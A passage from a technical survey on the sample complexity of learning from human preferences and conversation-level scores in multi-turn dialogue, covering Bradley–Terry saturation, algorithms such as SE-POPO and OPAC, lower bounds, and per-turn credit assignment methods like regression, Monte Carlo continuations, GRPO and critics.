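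Dividing every reward by $H$ to avoid this changes the choices that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, whereas it only changes the units when a rater scores every turn. Capping the total reward at 1 therefore assumes that people would choose a perfect conversation over a worthless one only 73% of the time. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) makes the corresponding assumption for single replies, which keeps the slope of the logistic function above $1/(2e)\approx 0.18$.

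Whether gaps grow with the length of a conversation is an empirical question. Raters may find long transcripts harder to judge, which would make their choices noisier and keep the gaps moderate. This would avoid saturation but give weaker evidence about each turn. If a good turn is worth only $1/H$ in the sum version, estimating its value to within 10% from random pairs takes about $800H$ comparisons, or 8,000 for ten turns. That is 20 times as many as when a good turn is worth 1, but the number grows only linearly in $H$.

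### Which conversations to compare

The exponential factor comes from the most lopsided pair of conversations the assumptions allow, and real data may contain few such pairs. The table shows how many comparisons are needed to estimate the value of a good turn to a standard error of 0.1, using the sum version with a true value of 1.

| Pair of ten-turn conversations | Chance that the better one wins | Comparisons needed |
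|---|---|---|
| Differ by 1 good turn | 73% | 510 |
| Differ by 2 | 88% | 240 |
| Differ by 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| Differ by 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |
| Two random conversations | varies | 400 |

The most useful pairs differ by two or three good turns, because the choice is mostly noise when the difference is smaller and almost entirely predictable when it is much larger. Random pairs are nearly as useful, since the good turns in one conversation largely cancel those in the other. Even at $H=100$, two random conversations typically differ by only about seven good turns, and around 600 comparisons are enough. In this example the number of random pairs needed grows roughly like $\sqrt H$, so the exponential bound is far too high for data like these.

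Saturation does greatly increase the number of comparisons needed when the opponent is much weaker than the conversations being ranked. Suppose two candidates have nine and ten good turns. Against each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and fewer than 20 comparisons separate them by two standard errors. Against a conversation with no good turns, they win 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, and the same separation takes about 110,000 comparisons for each candidate. A developer who keeps comparing an improving model with its original version moves toward this situation.

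A rule for choosing informative pairs can also cause this problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an active learner look for pairs whose feature difference is poorly covered by past data, as measured by $\|\phi-\phi'\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$. This rule treats a larger difference as more informative. In the ten-turn example, it would always compare the perfect conversation with the worthless one, which is the worst row of the table. A better rule would also account for how predictable the answer is.

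Comparing similar conversations also has a drawback, because a pair gives information only about the features on which the two conversations differ. Two conversations that branch at the last turn usually have a small gap, but they provide no evidence about the weights of the first nine positions. If they branch at the first turn, all the later user messages and replies may differ too, and the gap can become large again.

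Zhu and colleagues also analyze comparisons of two replies to the same transcript, assuming that raters choose according to the optimal Q-function and that this function is linear. The constant then has no explicit $H$. But the rater has to anticipate how the best possible assistant would continue the conversation. The Q-values of the two replies may also differ by as much as $H$ if the choice between them affects all the remaining turns.

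### Replacing the opponent as the policy improves

In online learning, where the developer can collect new comparisons during training, a changing opponent can remove the exponential dependence altogether. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove this for single replies whose rewards span a range of $R$. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works as follows:

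1. Choose an opponent policy, at first the reference policy.
2. In each of $T$ rounds, draw a prompt, generate one reply from the current policy and one from the opponent, and ask the rater to choose.
3. After each round, refit the policy to all the choices in this pass, with a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the opponent.
4. Make the mixture of the $T$ policies the new opponent and start again, for about $R$ passes in total.

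The bonus in the third step differs from those in earlier algorithms, which reward a policy for a high predicted reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the learner can estimate them well even where the reward itself is hard to pin down. Chen and colleagues then need to turn a good win rate into a high reward. Let $y^\star$ be the best reply and $y'$ the opponent's. They show that if $r(y)-r(y')\le 1$, then

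$$r(y^\star)-r(y) \le 20R\,\big[P(y^\star\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big].$$

When the opponent's reward is close to the best reply's, a policy that almost matches the best reply's win rate also almost matches its reward. This fails when the opponent is far behind, but a policy that wins nearly as often as the best reply must still be ahead of the opponent by a constant amount. Each pass therefore raises the opponent's reward until it is close enough for the inequality to apply.

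In the version of February 2025, the number of comparisons is of order

$$\frac{d\,R^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms, where $\mathcal R$ is the class of candidate rewards. The proof of this bound takes win probabilities to be linear in $d$ known features, an assumption that an appendix relaxes, and a KL penalty that vanishes as $T$ grows. In the older analyses a factor of up to $e^R$ multiplies the error, and hence $e^{2R}$ multiplies the number of comparisons. At $R=5$ the polynomial is actually the larger of the two, at 78,000 against 22,000. At $R=10$ it is 10 million against 485 million, and at $R=20$ the exponential is larger by a factor of more than 100 million.

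Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model in place of human raters. After two rounds of training, models that had learned from pairs of their own replies and models that had learned from comparisons with the original model both beat the original about 87% of the time. Their average rewards differed more, at −3.35 for the first group and −4.09 for the second. This fits the theory, because the win rate against a weak opponent had nearly stopped rising as the models improved. The full algorithm had only a small advantage, however, winning 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% for the best earlier exploration method. The implementation left out part of the bonus because generating the extra replies was too slow.

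Chen and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogue to future work. If a whole conversation replaced the single reply, $R$ would be of order $H$ and the bound on the data needed would grow like $H^7$, so doubling the number of turns would multiply it by 128. Even this bound does not follow directly from their result, because the algorithm relies on the closed-form optimum for single replies. That optimum assumes that the policy controls the entire output, but in a dialogue the user writes part of it.

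Another solution is to keep the exponential factor out of the main term of the regret. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) pair the reply that looks best under the current estimate with a challenger. They choose the challenger partly for its high estimated reward and partly because the gap between the two replies' rewards differs among reward functions that fit the data. For rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the main term of their regret is polynomial in $B$. The exponential factor appears only in the number of rounds with large errors, which grows like $\log T$. With $B=5$ that factor is already about 22,000, so the initial phase may still be long. Their result covers single replies too, but it doesn't require the reward to be linear.

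### What a linear reward means for a language model

In a language model, the natural features are the activations just before the last layer. Zhu and colleagues assume that the developer removes the last layer of a pre-trained model, freezes the rest and trains a new linear layer on top. They acknowledge in a footnote that training could also change the features in InstructGPT's reward model.

Freezing the features makes the loss convex, but it also limits what the reward model can learn. Suppose raters care whether the assistant contradicts something it wrote six turns earlier. If a weighted sum of the frozen activations can't express this, more comparisons will only bring the estimate closer to the best linear approximation. The theorem also no longer applies, because it assumes that the true reward is linear.

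Training the features weakens the guarantee in another way. For a nonlinear reward with bounded first and second derivatives, Zhu and colleagues' error bound has an extra term inside the square root. This term is proportional to the bound on the second derivative, includes a factor of $1/\gamma$ and does not shrink as $n$ grows. They left open how to remove it. The term may well come from the method of proof rather than a real failure, because they also show that the true parameters still minimise the expected loss when the reward is nonlinear. In a neural network, though, many settings of the weights can give the same rewards, and finding the minimum is harder because the loss is no longer convex.

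Summing rewards over turns is a separate assumption, and how restrictive it is depends on the features. If the state is the whole transcript, the last turn's features can in principle describe the entire conversation. The last turn could then receive the whole reward and every earlier turn zero, so additivity alone rules nothing out. It becomes restrictive when the features describe each turn separately, as the count of good turns does. If a model using this count were fitted to random pairs from the all-or-nothing version, it would value a good turn at only about 0.002. It would rank the perfect conversation first but give it an almost even chance of being preferred over any other, when the true odds are 73 to 27.

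*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) allows the reward to depend on the whole trajectory, instead of requiring it to be a sum over turns. It can therefore represent a judge who remembers one bad answer more than nine good ones, or who cares mainly about how the conversation ended. The learner still needs suitable features of whole conversations, and none of these theorems provides evidence about how people combine the turns into an overall judgment.

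### Larger classes of reward functions

With a more flexible model, one can aim to predict reward gaps accurately instead of recovering the weights. If a class of $N$ candidate reward functions contains the true one, one can choose the candidate under which the observed choices are most likely. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* bounds the sum of this candidate's squared errors in win probability over the data by $\log(N/\delta)$, where $\log N$ replaces the dimension $d$.

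Converting errors in probability into errors in reward again requires dividing by the slope. If gaps never exceed 1, this multiplies the squared error by at most 26. (The lemma has $2e\approx5.4$ because it omits a squaring.) With a million candidates, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square error in the predicted gap is at most about 0.2. If gaps can reach 10, the multiplier is 485 million and the same calculation gives a useless bound, so saturation remains a problem even though a flexible class removes the need for linearity.

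*Human-in-the-loop* (2022) extends learning from one-bit trajectory comparisons to general function classes, but its algorithm has to search the entire space of policies. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of comparisons. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The reward is still linear, but in a feature space that can have infinitely many dimensions, so it can be nonlinear in the original description of the state and action. Similar turns receive similar rewards, and the kernel determines how quickly the reward can change between them.

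Their algorithm, PROSTO, adds the kernel features over the turns, subtracts one conversation's total from the other's and fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It estimates the transitions separately, by kernel regression on the states it has observed, and explores by adding random noise to the estimated reward. In each of $K$ rounds it runs two policies from the same starting state and gets one label. If rewards per turn lie between 0 and 1, its total regret is at most of order

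$$\kappa\,\max\Big(H^{2.5}K^{1-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}},\;H^3K^{1-\frac{\beta-1}{2(\beta+1)}}\Big),$$

ignoring logarithms, where $\kappa$ is the largest inverse slope of the sigmoid for gaps between $-H$ and $H$. The number $\beta = 1+2\nu/m$ measures the smoothness $\nu$ of the functions relative to the number of dimensions $m$ of the original description.

For any $\beta>1$ the regret grows more slowly than $K$, so the average loss per round goes to zero. Pavlovic and colleagues were the first to prove this for preference feedback with such a broad family of kernels. But $\kappa$ grows like $e^H$ and is 22,000 for ten turns. With $\beta=2$ the dominant term in the regret bound grows like $K^{11/12}$, so halving the average loss takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for ten turns falls below the trivial loss of 10 per conversation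 only after about $10^{70}$ comparisons.

The rate would be even worse for text, because language models represent a transcript with thousands of numbers. With $m=1{,}000$ and $\nu=2.5$, $\beta$ is 1.005 and the exponent of $K$ differs from 1 by about six millionths. A useful rate would require the reward to be extremely smooth or to depend on only a few directions in the representation space. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and replies lie near a low-dimensional surface, but Pavlovic and colleagues' theorem has no term that would improve as a result.

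## The statistical price of one label per conversation

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision contributed to an outcome. When a rater gives a conversation a single score, the learner must infer $H$ unknown turn rewards from one noisy observation of their total. If the outcome is a sum, the lack of turn scores multiplies the data required by a power of $H$. For some other outcomes, and for some kinds of turn reward, the data requirement becomes exponential.

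### Solving for the turns

Suppose the learner must determine which of the two replies is better at each turn of the ten-turn example, and by how much. If raters reported exact totals, eleven conversations would be enough. In the first, the assistant would give reply A at every turn, and in each of the others it would switch one turn to reply B. The change in the total would be that turn's contribution. Real scores are noisy, so the learner needs many more conversations and has to estimate the contributions by least squares.

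Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analyze this method. One of their reasons for wanting a single score is that users who have to rate every step may lose patience and become more negative. For conversation $i$, let $d_i$ record how often each combination of state and reply occurred, and let $Z_i$ be the score. The estimate of the rewards is

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\;\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\langle d_i,r\rangle-Z_i\big)^2+\lambda\|r\|^2 ,$$

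where the small penalty $\lambda\|r\|^2$ keeps the solution unique. If the turn scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1, their sum has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt H/2$, or about 1.6 for ten turns. As with comparisons, the true rewards lie with high probability in an ellipsoid around $\hat r$. Its radius grows like $\sqrt{SAH}$, for $S$ states and $A$ replies, with no exponential factor because there is no sigmoid.

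The vector $d_i$ counts what actually happened, so a wrong model of the user doesn't distort the reward estimate, but it does make planning harder. If the learner knows how users respond, Efroni and colleagues prove a regret of order $SAH\sqrt K$ over $K$ conversations, for an algorithm that must solve a computationally hard maximization. If the learner also has to learn how users respond, their tractable algorithm has regret of order $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$. In the ten-turn example, with the turn number as the state, the bound on the average loss per conversation falls below half a point after about 160,000 conversations if user behavior is known and 320 million if it must be learned, ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither bound is useful when the state is the whole transcript, because both grow with the number of states $S$.

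Some contributions cannot be determined from any amount of data. For example, adding 0.1 to the reward of every first reply and subtracting 0.1 from the reward of every second reply leaves all totals the same. This ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of policies doesn't change either. The learner only has to predict the totals that a better policy would achieve, which is easier than recovering every turn reward.

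### Learning a policy from logged totals

Ren uses this fact in an algorithm for the offline setting, where the learner has $n$ logged conversations with one score each and cannot collect more. The algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), alternates between evaluating its current policy and improving it. It searches a class $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions and a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate Q-functions. Write $\widehat{\mathbb E}$ for the average over the log, $f_h(s,\pi)$ for the average of $f_h(s,y)$ over the replies of policy $\pi$, and $t_h = r_h(s_h,y_h)+f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},\pi)$. OPAC combines three losses:

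$$\mathcal L(\pi,f)=\sum_{h=1}^H\widehat{\mathbb E}\big[f_h(s_h,\pi)-f_h(s_h,y_h)\big],$$

$$\mathcal L^{\mathrm{BE}}(\pi,r,f)=\sum_{h=1}^H\Big\{\widehat{\mathbb E}\big[(f_h(s_h,y_h)-t_h)^2\big]-\min_{g\in\mathcal F_h}\widehat{\mathbb E}\big[(g(s_h,y_h)-t_h)^2\big]\Big\},$$

$$\mathcal L^{\mathrm{RM}}(r)=\widehat{\mathbb E}\Big[\Big(Z-\sum_{h=1}^H r_h(s_h,y_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The first loss is the estimated advantage of the current policy over the logged replies. If $f$ is the policy's true Q-function, the expected value of this loss is $J(\pi)-J(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the behavior policy that produced the log. The second is the Bellman error, which is small when the value of a reply equals its own reward plus the value of what follows. Because users answer unpredictably, even the true Q-function misses the target $t_h$ by a random amount. Subtracting the error of the best achievable fit removes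 this noise. The third loss is least squares on totals, as in Efroni and colleagues' method.

Starting from a policy that chooses uniformly among all replies, OPAC repeats two steps $K$ times:

1. Find the pair $(f_k,r_k)$ that minimizes $\mathcal L(\pi_k,f)+c\,\mathcal L^{\mathrm{BE}}(\pi_k,r,f)+c\,\mathcal L^{\mathrm{RM}}(r)$, where $c$ is a fixed weight.
2. Update the policy at every turn by $\pi_{k+1}(y\mid s)\propto\pi_k(y\mid s)\,e^{f_k(s,y)/\eta}$.

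The first step is pessimistic. Among the explanations that fit the scores reasonably well, it favors one in which the current policy does poorly compared with the logged replies, to avoid crediting the policy with rewards that the data don't support. The updates in the second step are small. For ten turns, two replies and 10,000 iterations, the recommended $\eta$ is about 425, so an estimated advantage of 1 raises the odds of a reply by about 0.2%. After training, the assistant picks one of the $K$ policies at random at the start of each conversation and follows it to the end.

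For turn rewards between 0 and 1 and scores between 0 and $H$, the suboptimality is at most of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}}{n}}+\frac{H^2}{\sqrt K},$$

ignoring logarithms. The per-turn coverage $C_{sa}$ is the largest factor by which the best policy visits some state and reply more often than the behavior policy does. With enough iterations, $H^4C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$ conversations suffice. If coin tosses produced the log of the ten-turn example, $C_{sa}$ is 2, and a gap of half a point takes on the order of 80,000 conversations.

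The theorem assumes that $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward and that $\mathcal F$ contains the Q-function of every policy in the class. It also assumes completeness, meaning that $\mathcal F$ contains the one-step Bellman update of each of its members under every candidate reward and policy. Small violations add an error proportional to $\sqrt{HC_{sa}}$.

A learned reward can fit the logged totals and still be wrong for a new policy. Suppose the reward model overrates every good reply by 0.1 and underrates every bad one by 0.1. In coin-toss conversations these errors largely cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.32 in the total. For a policy that always gives the good reply they add up to 1. OPAC's proof limits this kind of growth with an inequality for any function $g$ of a single turn:

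$$\Big(\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_h g(s_h,y_h)\Big]\Big)^2\le H\,C_{sa}\;\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_h g(s_h,y_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

In this example the squared error grows by a factor of 10, within the inequality's limit of 20. But the probability of a perfect conversation grows by a factor of 1,024 between the two policies, so a proof based on comparing whole conversations directly would give a much worse bound.

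The number of iterations could be a more serious obstacle for a language model. The $H^2/\sqrt K$ term omits a factor of $\sqrt{\log A}$, where $A$ is the number of possible replies. With this factor included, reducing the term to half a point takes about 14,000 iterations if there are two possible replies. With replies of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it takes about 46 million, and the algorithm must solve the first step's minimization exactly in each iteration. Starting from a pretrained model would help, because the same argument then gives a bound in which the KL divergence between the target policy and the starting policy replaces $\log A$.

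### Why a single score costs more

Ren also proves that some problems require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ conversations with any algorithm. The hard case closely resembles the ten-turn example. The state is just the turn number, and the conversation moves to the next turn whatever the assistant replies. At each turn, one reply has an expected reward of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other $(1-\Delta)/2$, and a hidden string of $H$ bits determines which is which. The behavior policy chooses either reply with equal probability. The score is either 0 or $H$, and the chance of getting $H$ equals the average turn reward. This is similar to a user giving the whole conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

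With $H=10$ and $\Delta=0.1$, a perfect conversation gets a thumbs up 55% of the time, and a conversation of ten bad replies gets one 45% of the time. Correcting one reply therefore raises the chance of a thumbs up by one percentage point, and the learner has to detect ten such effects from yes-or-no labels.

The proof bounds how much information these answers carry. If two keys differ at $m$ turns, the KL divergence between the data they produce is at most $8\Delta^2m/H^2$ per conversation, or 0.004 for keys that differ at five of the ten turns. There is a set of at least $e^{H/8}$ keys in which any two differ at $H/8$ or more turns. By Fano's inequality, which relates the error of a guess to the available information, a learner needs a total divergence of order $H$ to tell these keys apart. Each conversation contributes at most $8\Delta^2/H$, so the learner needs about $H^2/\Delta^2$ conversations.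 With fewer, it will often choose the worse reply at a constant fraction of the turns and lose an amount of order $H\Delta$. Setting $\varepsilon=H\Delta$ gives about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ conversations.

Ren compares this with the $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ baseline for conversations scored at every turn. The chain has no unpredictable user, exploration or poorly covered replies, so Ren attributes the extra factor of $H$ entirely to compressing $H$ rewards into one label.

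The amount of extra data needed with one label per conversation depends on the problem and on how noisy the label is. The $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ figure is a worst case over problems in which the learner may also have to predict the environment, and the chain is easier. The table compares three kinds of label on the chain, using least-squares standard errors. The middle column gives the number of conversations after which the 0.1 difference between two replies is twice its standard error.

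| What the learner sees | Conversations needed at $H=10$ | Growth for a total gap of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate scores, each 0 or 1 | 400 | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The sum of those ten scores | 4,000 | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| One label, 0 or 10 | 40,000 | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

Adding up ten noisy scores contributes one factor of $H$ to the penalty in Ren's theorem, because the noise from the other nine turns obscures the effect of each one. Reducing the sum to a thumbs up or down contributes another factor of $H$. A developer who collected careful scores out of ten might therefore avoid much of the penalty, provided that raters' scores are precise enough.

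Ren describes the upper and lower bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but one of those logarithms is large on the chain. OPAC's bound contains the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, Q-functions and policies. The chain has $2^H$ possible keys, so this logarithm is of order $H$, and the full guarantee is closer to $H^5/\varepsilon^2$. Plain least squares achieves $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ on the chain, so the lower bound is more accurate.

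The lower bound describes growth but is of little use for planning a dataset. It applies only when there are at least $64H^2$ conversations, which is 640,000 for 100 turns, and with that many it guarantees only that the loss is at least 0.012 points out of 100.

### Comparisons instead of scores

If raters compare pairs of logged conversations, OPAC needs only one change, which is to replace least squares on totals with logistic regression on differences between totals. Ren assumes that the first conversation wins with probability $\sigma(\gamma z)$ when its total is higher by $z$, where $\gamma$ sets how decisive raters are. Because comparisons leave the reward's level open, the proof controls only the variance of the error in the total. The resulting bound is

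$$\sqrt{1+\frac1\alpha}\;\bigg[H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{c'HC_{sa}}{n}}\bigg],\qquad \alpha=\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\sigma(\gamma H)\,\sigma(-\gamma H).$$

The abstract presents this as the same dependence on the horizon as for scores, up to constants of the preference model, but one of those constants, $\alpha$, also depends on $H$. Totals range from 0 to $H$, and $\alpha$ reflects the slope of the sigmoid at the largest possible gap, where the curve is flattest. With $\gamma=1$, the factor $1+1/\alpha$ multiplies the number of comparisons by 11 for one turn, 44,000 for ten turns and 970 million for 20. The other constant, $c'$, grows much more slowly, so the number of comparisons in this guarantee grows like $H^4e^H$.

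If raters become less decisive as conversations get longer, so that $\gamma=1/H$, the factor is only about $10H^2$. The guarantee then requires on the order of $H^6/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, which is polynomial in $H$ but grows quickly. For randomly chosen pairs, the exponential bound is probably far too pessimistic, like the earlier bound for logistic regression.

### When one bad turn ruins the score

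In the all-or-nothing version the exponential cost is real. Ren keeps the chain and the secret key but gives a score of 1 only if every reply matches the key. Given $n$ coin-toss conversations, any learner has an expected suboptimality, for some keys, of at least

$$\frac14\big(1-n\,2^{1-H}\big).$$

The argument considers two possible keys. The learner can tell them apart only if the log contains a conversation that matches one of them. Otherwise, all the scores are zero under both keys, and the learner has to guess. Each conversation has a $2\cdot2^{-H}$ chance of matching. With at most $2^{H-2}$ conversations, the expected loss is therefore at least 1/8. That limit is 256 conversations for $H=10$ turns, about 262,000 for 20 and 268 million for 30.

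A single success reveals the entire key, while a failure rules out only one of the $2^H$ patterns, so almost all the data consists of failures collected before the first success. To have a 95% chance of at least one success in the log, a developer needs about 3,100 conversations at $H=10$ and 3.1 million at $H=20$. If raters marked each turn as right or wrong, one conversation would reveal the whole key for any $H$, because a wrong mark shows that the other reply is right.

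The barrier also depends on how bad the behavior policy is. An assistant that gives the right reply 90% of the time completes 35% of ten-turn conversations and 12% of 20-turn conversations without a mistake. The learner hardly needs the scores in that case, because the right reply is the more common one at each turn. The theorem matters more for tasks that the existing assistant almost never completes.

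### Two ways to lose information

To separate tractable outcomes from hopeless ones, Ren defines two coefficients for outcomes that are a known function of the turn rewards. Write $R(\tau;r)$ for the outcome of conversation $\tau$ under turn rewards $r$. The first coefficient is

$$\kappa=\sup_{r\ne r'}\frac{\sum_h\mathbb E_\mu\big[(r_h-r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_\mu\big[(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r'))^2\big]}.$$

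$\kappa$ is large when two reward functions differ on individual turns but predict nearly the same outcomes. In the all-or-nothing chain, two keys that differ at every turn predict different outcomes for only two of the $2^H$ reply patterns, so $\kappa$ is at least $H2^{H-1}$, which is 5,120 for 10 turns and about 10 million for 20. Ren shows that the squared error in the recovered turn rewards is at most proportional to $\kappa/n$, and that a dependence of this kind is unavoidable for the pair of reward functions that is hardest to tell apart.

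The second coefficient, $\chi$, has the same numerator, but its denominator is the squared difference between the one-step targets that the two rewards produce when the learner works backward through the turns. If the outcome is the sum of the turn rewards, the value of the later turns cancels in this difference, so $\chi$ is 1. If the outcome is all-or-nothing, the learner multiplies each turn's reward by the chance that all later turns succeed. When the policy chooses each reply by coin toss, that chance is 1/512 after the first of ten turns, so a difference of 1 in the first reward shrinks to 1/512 in the target. The denominator squares this difference, so $\chi$ is at least 262,144. If some logged reply leaves no chance of success, $\chi$ is infinite.

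Both losses appear in the guarantee for a generalized version of OPAC. If outcomes are at most $V$, and $L$ limits how sharply the outcome rule reacts to a turn reward, the suboptimality is of order

$$V^2L\sqrt{\frac{\kappa H^2C_{sa}}{n}}+V^2L\sqrt{\frac{\chi H^4}{n}}.$$

This is polynomial in $H$ if $\kappa$ and $\chi$ are. The learner must know the rule that combines the turns, and the outcome from any turn onward must be a linear function of the outcome from the next turn onward, with a slope between 0 and 1.

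The bound can be a poor estimate of how much data a particular problem needs. In the ten-turn all-or-nothing chain, the $\kappa$ term alone requires 400 million conversations for a gap of 0.05, although about 3,100 would probably include a success. $\kappa$ can also be misleading for ordinary sums. Moving 0.1 of reward from the second turn to the first in every conversation changes no total, so $\kappa$ is infinite if the class contains both versions. For sums, Ren avoids this problem with the inequality for totals given earlier, which doesn't require the learner to recover the turn rewards.

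Two of Ren's other examples resemble plausible ways of judging a dialogue. In one, the game ends at the first turn with a non-positive reward, as when a user gives up, and the score is the total reward. Rewards of 1, 1 and −1 then give a score of 1, and so do ten turns worth 0.1 each. The learner can't tell from the score whether a conversation started well and collapsed at the third turn or made slow progress throughout. In the other example, the score is the reward of the best turn. If the last turn always has a reward of 1 and every earlier turn has a lower reward, every conversation gets the same score and the learner learns nothing about the earlier turns.

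### An exponential gap after two turns

Learning from only the sum of turn rewards can also require exponentially more conversations than learning from each turn's reward, even when a conversation has just two turns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves this for generalized linear rewards, where each turn's reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of $d$ features. In the paper's example, a learner who sees only the total needs a number of conversations exponential in $d$, even though the transitions are known. With a separate reward for each turn, existing algorithms need only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

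The difficulty is that a sum of two well-behaved nonlinear functions need not be well-behaved. Suppose the unknown weights form a vector $\theta$ of length 1, and the assistant chooses its first reply by choosing a feature vector $\phi$, also of length 1. The second turn then has features $-\phi$, so whatever the first reply gains on a feature, the second loses. Apart from a constant that keeps rewards positive, let the reward of a turn with weighted sum $u$ be

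$$q(u)=\begin{cases}u/2 & \text{if } u\le 1/2,\\ u-1/4 & \text{if } u>1/2.\end{cases}$$

This function rises everywhere, so a learner who sees the first turn's reward can work out $\langle\theta,\phi\rangle$ from it, and without noise, $d$ suitable replies determine $\theta$. The total reward is $q(u)+q(-u)$, which is zero whenever $u$ lies between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. It rises above zero only when $\phi$ points nearly along $\theta$ or nearly opposite to it. With 100 features, a random direction does so about once in 10 million tries, and every total before that is zero.

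In the all-or-nothing chain, the rule for combining turns hides the information, and the amount of data needed grows with the number of turns. Here the turn rewards are added together, and the difficulty comes from their shape, so the amount of data needed grows with the number of features instead. If the turn rewards were linear, their sum would also be linear, and least squares would work again.

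Ren's polynomial bound for sums still holds in such problems, but its coverage term $C_{sa}$ can be exponentially large in $d$, as it is when the log is spread evenly over all directions. A log that covers the best reply well must already contain many replies close to the right direction. Coverage also determines the difficulty when the learner chooses its own conversations. For that setting, Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound proportional to coverability, the per-turn coverage that the best possible data distribution would give. For this to be consistent with their lower bound, coverability must be exponential in $d$ in the hard problem.

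## Dividing one label among the turns

A developer who has only one label per conversation can still give the learner a signal at every turn. The main ways are to split the label by regression, to continue the conversation many times from a chosen turn, to train a network that predicts the final score, and to ask a judge. Only the judge adds information beyond what outcome labels provide, and it also introduces new errors.

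### Splitting the total

Regression on totals estimates the reward of each turn. OPAC does this while it learns a policy, but Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, make it a separate first step. They fit turn rewards to the totals in half of the logged conversations and write the fitted rewards into the other half. Any offline algorithm that expects a reward at every turn can then use the relabeled data. If the true reward belongs to the class $\mathcal R$ and totals lie between 0 and 1, the fitted reward $\hat r$ misjudges the value of a policy $\pi$ by at most order

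$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For $H=10$ turns, a million candidate rewards and $C_{sa}=2$, reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 13 million conversations, ignoring constants. Ren's later inequality for totals replaces $H^3$ with $H$ in this calculation, which lowers the number of conversations to about 130,000.

This method's variance doesn't depend on how many turns are left, because noise from all the other turns affects the estimate for the first reply as much as for the last. Its bias comes from assuming that the conversation's reward is the sum of the turn rewards, so in the all-or-nothing version it badly undervalues the reply that completes a perfect conversation.

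When the labels are comparisons instead of scores, the error bound grows by a factor of $Ve^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. Jia and colleagues call this exponential dependence a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model. That seems too strong, since SE-POPO avoids it for single replies by collecting new comparisons against better alternatives.

### Continuing from a chosen turn

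A developer can estimate the Q-value of a reply by freezing the transcript after it, letting some policy $\mu$ finish the conversation several times, and averaging the final scores. This Monte Carlo estimate is unbiased for $Q^\mu$ however many turns remain, if the user in the continuations behaves like the real one. Since a person can't answer the same message afresh 20 times, a language model usually simulates the user, and its mistakes bias the estimate no matter how many continuations are run.

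The variance depends on how many turns are left. The table shows roughly how many continuations of each reply are needed for the gap between a good and a bad reply to reach twice its standard error, if all earlier replies were good.

| Turns left after the reply | Sum, coin-toss policy | All-or-nothing, coin-toss policy | All-or-nothing, 90% good replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 18 | 2,000 | 6 |
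| 19 | 38 | 2 million | 26 |
| 99 | 198 | $10^{30}$ | 140,000 |

*The Variance of Thought* (2026) proves the exponential growth for all-or-nothing tasks. An unbiased estimate of a small success probability p takes about 1/p samples.

Estimating every turn this way takes a lot of computation. A single continuation from each turn of a ten-turn conversation adds 45 turns, and a full tree with two replies per turn has 1,024 endings. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional support dialogue, avoids such trees by combining the return from each turn onward with the immediate reward. Gao and colleagues use only two continuations of a shared transcript.

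The option that needs the least computation is to base every turn's credit on the conversation's final score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several conversations from the same opening, subtracts the group's average score from each score, divides by the standard deviation and gives the result to every turn. Because the final score is a sample of what followed each reply, the update is unbiased apart from the effects of the normalization. However, it has the variance of a single continuation, and as *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out, a useful question, an error and its later repair all get the same credit. If all scores in the group are equal, the credit is zero. With the coin-toss policy in the all-or-nothing version, this happens in 99% of groups of eight.

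### Training a critic

A critic is a network that estimates $V$ by predicting the final score from the transcript so far. The credit for a turn is its immediate reward plus the change in the prediction. Because the critic learns from many conversations, this credit varies less than the final score of a single conversation, but any error in the critic biases the credit.

That error tends to be larger early in an interaction. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) compares critics with averages over many continuations in two text environments, the household tasks of ALFWorld and the online shopping tasks of WebShop. The critics were trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm. When more steps remained, they explained less of the variation in value and ranked possible actions less reliably. Continuations also take the most computation at these early steps.

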